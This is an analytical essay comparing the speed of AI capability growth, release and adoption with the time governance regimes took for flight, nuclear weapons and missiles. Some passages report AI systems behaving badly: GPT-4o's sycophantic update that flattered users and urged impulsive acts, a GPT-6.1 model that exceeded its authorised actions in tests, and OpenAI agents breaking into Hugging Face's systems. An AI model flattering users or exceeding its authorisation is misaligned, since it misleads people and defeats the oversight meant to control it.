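Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and reported on 5 November that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, they were improving 1.9 times as fast (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

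Outsiders cannot check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

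The public data suggest a smaller change so far. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is 17% faster than Epoch's 14, well short of double. Timing could explain some of the difference, since METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Epoch's earlier trend predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

### Benchmarks that fill up

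Some tests reach their ceiling within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. METR said in January 2026 that relatively few of its tasks were still too hard for the latest models, and four months later it stopped trusting results above 16 hours.

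When the best models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it shows that they can do tasks of that kind under test conditions, but it can no longer rank them or show whether progress has slowed. If every leading model already wins a game nine times out of ten, a model twice as good would score only slightly higher. Slay the Spire has higher difficulty settings, so models that win almost every game at the basic level have not necessarily mastered it.

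Some apparent ceilings come from faulty tests. Epoch has started reviewing benchmarks, and of the four it reached a verdict on that October, it rated one as verified and three as flawed. If a test's answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model would score below 100%, so a score that stops rising may not reflect a limit in the models.

A regulator using a benchmark to identify the most capable AI models would have to replace it regularly. If a law required extra checks on models that score above 80% on a certain test, nearly every new model might qualify within a year, including cheap ones. The index is less prone to this problem because Epoch adds new tests, but its scores depend on Epoch's choice of tests and statistical method. A government that wrote an index score into law would be relying on a private organisation not to change either.

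### Computing power and price

Developers improve models partly by using more computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

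If the computing capacity added each year is 2.5 times what was added the year before, at least 60% of all the capacity ever installed is less than a year old. Some proposals would have inspectors track AI by counting chips, but an inventory that was a year out of date would miss most of the world's computing power. Nuclear inspectors have rarely faced such growth in the amount of material they must account for.

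Companies also need chips to serve their customers, so only part of their computing capacity goes to training any one model. Comparing doubling times also does not show how much progress comes from chips. METR's horizon has doubled more than twice for each doubling of new capacity, but part of the gain must come from better methods, because the price of a given level of ability is also falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this price is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. That claim depends on which technologies count as transformative, since DNA sequencing, for example, has also become cheaper very quickly.

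Growth in computing power could slow if chip factories or power stations cannot keep up. METR's researchers at Anthropic saw no evidence of a major obstacle in computing power, data or methods over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. But their view changed several times during the 11 weeks, and METR says it is not confident in this conclusion.

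## How fast AI systems are released, copied and adopted

METR's time horizon and Epoch's index track what the best models can do in tests. Those abilities affect other people only after a developer releases the model and people use it. The stages of invention, release, use and effect each have their own speed. Invention ends when a developer has a working system, and release is when outsiders can get access to it. Use means that people rely on the system for something, rather than just having access to it. Effect is a measurable change in the economy or in security, such as more output per worker or more successful break-ins.

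OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of models. The Comet jet airliner took almost three years to go from its first flight to its first paying passengers.

### Why software reaches users quickly

A trained model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, while Boeing had to build every 707 separately. Most users never receive the file, because the model runs on the developer's computers and they use it through a website or an app. When the developer replaces the model, the product changes for everybody, with nothing to install. Unlike a new airliner, the replacement generally doesn't need an authority's approval first.

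In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff monitoring usage and feedback could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million.

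The cause was a change in training. Developers refine a model by scoring its answers with a set of reward signals and adjusting it to produce more answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

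OpenAI completed its own checks before releasing the update. Automated tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had a test for sycophancy, and the company launched based on the good results. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the answers were aimed too much at pleasing them. An outside certifier using the same tests would probably have passed the update too, much as the Air Registration Board passed the Comet's cabin.

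The withdrawal took days, while the Comet kept its certificate for three months after the Elba crash. A server update can spread a fault to every user, and another can remove it, provided somebody notices. Users noticed the model's flattery within days. A fault that appears rarely, or only after months of use, would spread just as fast and might remain. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

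OpenAI says it made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. It did not announce the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to block launches over behaviour problems as well as safety problems.

### Published weights do not come back

OpenAI could undo its update because the model had never left its computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. While a model stays on its own servers, the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, add filters and withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, other people can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody can monitor them, and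 the release cannot be undone.

Permanence is also a large part of open models' appeal. A hospital or company that runs its own copy keeps its data to itself, and no supplier can change the model, as OpenAI did to everyone using GPT-4o. Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

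### How long until somebody else has it

Military planners have long cared about how quickly a second country acquires a weapon after the first. The table compares this gap in the main Cold War cases with the lag of open-weight models. Each weapons row measures the gap from test to test or from deployment to deployment.

| Capability | First holder | Second holder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb (test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
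| Megaton-range thermonuclear weapon (test) | United States, October 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
| ICBM (long-range flight) | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| MIRVs on land-based missiles (deployment) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1974 | About 4 years |
| General AI ability (release) | Closed frontier models | Best open-weight models | About 4 months |

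The thermonuclear gap shortens to nine months if it includes a much smaller bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, which drew part of its energy from fusion.

The last row understates how quickly rivals match each other in AI, because it compares the frontier with models anyone can download. Companies that keep their models closed match each other much faster, in one case within two weeks, which nuclear powers never did. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. Epoch AI scored all three between 155 and 157 on its index, with margins of error far wider than the differences.

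The four-month lag between closed and open-weight models comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and covers January to May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at around three months. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found a lag of 3.4 months for one model. It explains that this kind of lag is the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored as high. When the open-weight model is released, the best closed model may be well ahead of both.

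The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch also puts the average gap at eight points on its index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch uses to illustrate the gap, came out more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost half. This may be because developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to tests that everybody can see. However, the essay notes that it could be overstating the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse than the originals.

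The lag is similar for cyber attack skills. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. Epoch estimated the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight developers will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Even an eight-month lag would be about half the shortest gap between the superpowers in the table.

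All these counts measure the time between public releases, so they understate the lead of a closed model that its developer has been testing in private for months. If closed developers start holding their models back, the measured lag will shrink even if nobody else has caught up.

### A matched capability is not an arsenal

The Soviet Union's 1949 test proved that it could build a bomb, but building a large force took years because every further bomb needed its own plutonium and an aircraft able to carry it to a target. Even later, when the factories and missiles already existed and a single missile could carry several warheads (MIRVs), the Soviet Union added only about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

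Unlike a warhead, missile or jet, an AI model can be copied for free. Running the copies costs money, so the nearest equivalent of an arsenal is computing power. AISI's test attack on a simulated company network cost an estimated $46 a run with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and roughly $85 with the closed models it compared. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19 a run but got less far. A criminal could afford a hundred such runs, but running a hundred thousand at once would take a data centre of a size few organisations own. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets the capability the frontier had several months earlier, but not the computing power to do as much work with it as OpenAI or Google could do with their models.

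Some uses of AI need little computing power. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips reached the level of frontier models within a year. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes for the Firefox browser that were published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The Soviet Union built an industry to become the second country with the bomb, whereas people can download an open-weight model the day it is released.

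### How many people use AI, and how much

ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022. Growth then slowed, with about 200 million users a year later, before picking up again to reach 500 million in April 2025. Altman said it had 800 million weekly users that October. The early count included anyone who used ChatGPT within a month rather than a week, so the series understates the growth.

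In surveys reported by Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in the third quarter of 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 61.8%, a fairly steady rise of about ten percentage points a year. Over the same 21 months, the time horizon of the best models would have doubled about five times at the rate METR has measured since 2023.

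Bick, Blandin and Deming also compared AI with earlier technologies, measuring adoption of each from its first mass-market product. By late 2024 nearly 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI, a faster start than either the personal computer or the internet. At work, AI spread only as fast as the PC. The Decoder reports that PC use at work took three years from the launch of IBM's machine in 1981 to reach 25%. It also points out that PCs and the internet cost more and needed more equipment, which makes the comparison awkward. People could try ChatGPT by opening a website on a computer or phone they already owned, while a household's first computer in 1983 was a large purchase.

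Older technologies spread even more slowly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone closer to six. It also finds that adoption times have long been falling, so some of AI's speed continues an old trend.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks, and the share saying they use it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that growth rate, it would double in a little over two years. Older figures from this survey are not comparable because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and then widened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* finds that in Europe the share of firms using AI for any purpose is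 on average five times the share using it for production. The US figure on the narrow question was about 7% in early 2025, and the apparent tripling from there to 22% is largely due to the change of question.

These counts also combine occasional and frequent users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of people who use AI do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day. Since 62% of adults use AI, about 15% of adults use it daily.

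*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers on which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they used AI for. More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%, and no single task does. The paper calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People in the same job, doing nearly the same work, often differ in whether they use AI. People with more freedom in their jobs use it more. Clerical workers use it less than forecasts of its usefulness would suggest, possibly because of rules on compliance and data privacy.

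They also found that workers who start using AI for one task tend to take it up for others. If the main barrier is learning to use it the first time, workers will use it for more tasks even if the models don't improve. The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it, since keen people might adopt everything sooner.

Evidence on the last stage, effect, is more limited. In late 2024, workers reported time savings equal to about 1.4% of all hours worked. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and they found no clear link between AI use and employment.

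### The argument that diffusion stays slow

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI's effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, not that it will matter little. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, of which only the first two can move at the speed of software. Developers first build models and then turn them into products. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

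*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

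They particularly object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with Facebook and Instagram, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. They suggest that AI feels faster than earlier technologies because people used to have years between hearing about a technology and being able to afford it. Now everyone has access on the first day and has to keep deciding whether to use it.

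Institutions change more slowly and less predictably than individual habits. The two authors give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone. Better AI models would not remove that obstacle, so the authors expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses for the user when to reason. So hundreds of millions of people had been ignoring a capability, and one change on OpenAI's servers brought much of it into use. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly count this as ordinary product development, but it also suggests that some habits that look like human inertia are really the result of poor design, which a company can fix overnight. Hospital procedures and liability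 law can't be changed that way.

The blogger oliviahelens, another critic, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, thinks the debate depends on whether AI will come to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks outside the AI system, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

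Their case is also stronger for some effects than for others. For productivity to rise across an economy, millions of people and thousands of organisations have to change how they work, and the surveys show them doing so slowly. But an attack on a computer network needs only one capable group willing to use the tool, and the Firefox result did not depend on deeper adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy for such risks is resilience, meaning defences that hold up against threats nobody predicted, but stronger defences can spread only as fast as organisations such as hospitals and town councils adopt them.

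### Holding a model back

Developers decide whether to release a model to everyone at once, and in 2026 they more often chose not to. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. At the end of September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI has continued the series, and Epoch has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

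This restraint depends on developers keeping control of their models. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but so far, reportedly, no open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

If open-weight developers stay four to seven months behind, defenders have roughly that long with a restricted model before attackers can get something similar without safeguards. The restriction might lengthen this period a little, because some developers improve their models by training them on a rival's answers, which they cannot do without access to the rival's model. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web, says the two sides cannot use those months equally well, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

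## How long regimes took to follow breakthroughs

The lag between a breakthrough and its regime can vary widely with the dates chosen, and most technologies have more than one candidate date for each. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but most states had no duty to let its inspectors check all their nuclear material until the NPT took effect in 1970. The nuclear lag is 12 years if measured from the bomb to the agency, and 31 years if measured from the discovery to the treaty.

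The sensible starting date for measuring the delay depends on what the regime governs. Air treaties settle how one country's aircraft may fly in another's airspace. That question hardly arose until Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909, six years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

AI has at least four plausible starting dates. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much larger model than its predecessors that could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT to the public.

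Some would say that AI's breakthrough has not happened yet. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an inspectorate concerned future systems, and Hatz describes several studies that treat 1938 to 1945 as the closest parallel to AI today. Physicists then knew that a bomb was possible, but nobody had built one. On this view, AI's regime lag has not begun, and governments can still act early. But the nuclear precedent is discouraging. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success at best, according to Grace. Niels Bohr unsuccessfully urged Churchill and Roosevelt to plan for international control before the first test.

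The table uses an early and a late starting date for each technology:

- Flight: the Wright brothers (1903) and Blériot (1909)
- Fission: its discovery (1938) and the first test (1945)
- Long-range missiles: the first V-2 attacks (1944) and the R-7 test (1957)
- AI: the image contest (2012) and ChatGPT (2022)

| Technology | Step | Date | Years from early start | Years from late start | Legal force |
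|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Paris Convention | October 1919 | 15.8 | 10.2 | Binding |
| Flight | Chicago Convention | December 1944 | 41.0 | 35.4 | Binding |
| Flight | ICAO founded | April 1947 | 43.3 | 37.7 | Binding |
| Fission | Baruch Plan | June 1946 | 7.5 | 0.9 | Never adopted |
| Fission | IAEA founded | July 1957 | 18.6 | 12.0 | Binding |
| Fission | NPT signed | July 1968 | 29.5 | 23.0 | Binding |
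| Missiles | SALT I | May 1972 | 27.7 | 14.8 | Binding on two states |
| Missiles | Missile Technology Control Regime | April 1987 | 42.6 | 29.7 | Voluntary |
| AI | UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | 9.1 | −1.0 | Voluntary |
| AI | Bletchley summit | November 2023 | 11.1 | 0.9 | Voluntary |
| AI | Council of Europe convention opened for signature | September 2024 | 11.9 | 1.8 | Not in force |
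| AI | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | 12.9 | 2.7 | Advisory |
| AI | US–China incident channel | September 2026 | 14.0 | 3.8 | Political pledge |

For aircraft, nuclear bombs and missiles, the first binding agreement came 10 to 15 years after the late starting date and 16 to 28 years after the early one. November 2026 was 4 years after AI's late starting date and 14 years after its early one. In calendar time, governments are not yet slower with AI than they were with the older technologies.

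Governments also began talks about as quickly after ChatGPT's release as they had after the first nuclear test. The UN General Assembly set up an atomic energy commission six months after the test, and the United States presented the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear technology, five months after that. The Bletchley summit in Britain took place 11 months after ChatGPT's release.

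### Which AI agreements bind anyone

UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI appeared a year before ChatGPT, so the lag is negative if measured from 2022 to the first common principles. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted the recommendation. The United States was not then a member and did not adopt it after rejoining in 2023. At Bletchley, 28 countries agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, but neither that agreement nor UNESCO's recommendation obliges governments to do anything.

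The closest thing to a binding treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, which is separate from the European Union, adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and states could sign it from that September. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member state, so all three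 were still needed.

Under the law of treaties, signing creates a weak duty not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio follows, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is a binding treaty in form but so far works mainly as a statement of support. Governments get credit for signing without having to change their laws. Once the convention takes effect, its parties will meet regularly to interpret it and review how states apply it. Some governments may hesitate to join because those meetings could gradually narrow their choices at home. The EU was able to ratify first partly because its AI Act already covered much of what the convention requires.

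Slow ratification is common. The Paris Convention entered into force 33 months after signature and the Chicago Convention after 28, while the AI convention had been open for signature for 26 months in November 2026. But it was still four ratifications short of entering into force, and it would apply to the companies that build frontier models only indirectly. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures.

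The EU's AI Act is binding law in 27 countries, and foreign companies must follow it if they sell AI systems in the EU. The EU adopted it in June 2024, less than 19 months after ChatGPT's release. If a regional law counts as an international regime, Europe's lag was very short. But the Act places no obligations on governments outside the EU, and the United States and China have no say in how the EU amends it.

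UN member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024 that proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Governments held the first dialogue in Geneva later that month, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes new co-chairs preparing the next one. Neither the panel, which supplies evidence, nor the dialogue can make rules.

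The most ambitious recent proposal came from Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that its signatories want companies to test models before deployment and allow independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability levels, which they did not specify. President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, governments and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety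 Push*, 2026).

Separately, the United States and China announced in September 2026 a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

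Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told a television interviewer that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and later to any "major military operation", which leaves the scope of the agreement unclear.

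Whether AI's lag is over depends on what counts as a regime. If a joint statement of principles is enough, the lag was short. By that standard, though, the nuclear lag ended in November 1945, when the American, British and Canadian leaders jointly called for international control of atomic energy, and that is not the usual date for the start of the nuclear regime. A regime can also set specific rules without legal force. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is voluntary, but its members agreed to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, so a government can tell whether a particular sale breaks the rule. Most AI declarations contain nothing so specific. If a regime needs a specific rule that covers both the United States and China, AI's lag is not over.

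### Counting the lag in doublings

A year of delay matters more when a technology is changing quickly, so one can also measure a lag by how many times a performance measure doubles in the meantime. The calculation is a simple division:

lag in doublings = length of the lag / doubling time

ICAO takes about two years to adopt a standard. In the 1950s, the yield-to-weight ratio of nuclear weapons doubled every 18 to 21 months, so by the time a rule that took two years to write was finished, bombs would have been about two and a half times as efficient as when drafting began. METR's time horizon for AI has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, AI models would be able to do tasks nearly 50 times as long after the same two years.

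The next table applies the method to some of the lags above, using the average doubling time of 18 months for nuclear weapons and 131 days for AI. For missiles, it counts halvings of CEP at the average American rate of one every five to six years.

| Interval | Length | Measure | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test to Baruch Plan | 11 months | Yield-to-weight ratio | 0.6 |
| First nuclear test to IAEA | 12 years | Yield-to-weight ratio | 8 |
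| First nuclear test to NPT | 23 years | Yield-to-weight ratio | 10 |
| First ICBM to SALT I | 15 years | CEP (halvings) | 2.5 to 3 |
| ChatGPT to Bletchley summit | 11 months | Time horizon | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT to November 2026 | 4 years | Time horizon | 11 |

In four years AI has gone through more doublings than nuclear weapons did in the 12 years before the IAEA or in the 23 years before the NPT. But at the slower rate METR found for the whole period since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, the AI figure in the last row would fall to about seven and a half doublings, roughly level with the eight that preceded the IAEA.

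The NPT row is only two doublings larger than the IAEA row because the record yield-to-weight ratio stopped rising in about 1960. By this measure, the negotiators fell no further behind the technology in the last eight years before the NPT. A delay in AI rules would likewise matter less if the time horizon stopped rising, but METR has seen no sign of that.

Doublings of different measures are not strictly comparable, because the number of doublings depends on what is measured. Blast distance, for example, grows only with the cube root of yield, so measuring it instead of yield, for bombs of the same weight, would give fewer than three doublings between the first test and the IAEA. Epoch's index covers the same AI models as METR's time horizon but has no meaningful doubling time.

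Some doublings also matter little to a given regime, as those of warhead efficiency did to the NPT. The relevant measure for that treaty was the number of states that had tested a bomb, which rose from one in 1945 to five in 1964. Those 2.3 doublings in 19 years were slow enough for diplomats to follow.

Comparing doublings is therefore most useful for a single technology over time. It shows that two years of drafting left AI regulators further behind in 2026 than it would have in 2020, when the same measure was growing more slowly. It is much weaker evidence that an AI regulator in 2026 is worse off than a nuclear diplomat was in 1957.

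### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear diplomacy began quickly but then failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. He based the plan on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists had written a few months earlier. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no state could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first, and the plan failed after long debates in the commission.

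Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this period in 2021 for lessons about AI. In Hatz's summary, they describe a rare moment between 1944 and 1951 when the shock of the bomb led governments to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Support then faded because of the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. They argue that secrecy damaged debate within governments and trust between them.

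Boudreaux and colleagues at the research institute RAND give more weight to the plan's content. They conclude that the Soviet government rejected it because it looked like a way to make American nuclear dominance permanent. On their account, rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

The explanations are compatible, and the speed of the technology is not the cause in either. When Baruch spoke, the American arsenal was a handful of bombs much like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and no other state had tested a weapon. Slower weapons development would have given the negotiators more time before the first Soviet test, which came in 1949, but there is little reason to think that time alone would have settled who should disarm first.

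The RAND explanation raises a difficult question for AI. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the two presidents met. Chinese officials could easily see an AI regime designed on those terms as an attempt to preserve an American advantage. More hopefully, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argues in The Straits Times that Trump is freer to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

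### What ended each lag

The lag between a breakthrough and a regime might end when governments come to share an interest in rules, when a shock forces them to act, or when the technology develops to the point where rules are workable.

For flight, all three seem to have played a part. European governments met in Paris in 1910 but could not agree on how far a state could close its airspace to foreign aircraft. The First World War then showed the harm aircraft could do to a country below. The victors wrote the Paris Convention during the 1919 peace negotiations, the same year that regular passenger flights began between London and Paris. The Second World War had a similar effect. By 1944 large aircraft routinely crossed oceans, and the countries that met in Chicago wanted airlines to be able to use those routes after the war.

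Shared interest best explains the nuclear treaties. The explosions of 1945 were as great a shock as any technology has produced, but they led to the Baruch Plan, not to an agreement. The IAEA grew out of a speech by President Eisenhower in December 1953, when the Soviet Union had its own bomb and many countries wanted nuclear power. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Shared interest may also help explain why the limited test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis.

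SALT also depended on technical progress, because the two sides relied on satellites to count each other's launchers. By 1969 the Soviet Union had a large enough force for its leaders to accept limits without accepting inferiority. The MTCR was easier to establish because it began with only seven governments, all of which wanted to stop other countries from acquiring missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.

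The shock for AI came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together for the first time in a real system. The brief appeared on the same day as the Finnish and Norwegian call, and four days before the announcement of the US–China channel. The timing suggests that the incident helped bring about the channel, but both governments referred to their "next" exchange, which implies that talks had already begun.

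The nearest nuclear equivalent of the US–China channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963. It came almost 18 years after the first bomb, while the AI channel came less than four years after ChatGPT. The first limits on nuclear testing followed within two months, though the hotline itself did not limit any weapon.

Technical readiness for AI rules is harder to judge. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. That is a serious problem if governments are waiting for proof of danger. Even with proof, governments have to want the same agreement, and they did not when Baruch presented his plan, though the world had already seen Hiroshima.

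AI rivals catch up with each other much faster than the superpowers did, which might make agreement easier if shared vulnerability is what produces it. The NPT also depended on a small group of nuclear states that could agree to keep others out. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so the leading AI powers may reach a balance between themselves and still have no way to stop the technology from spreading.

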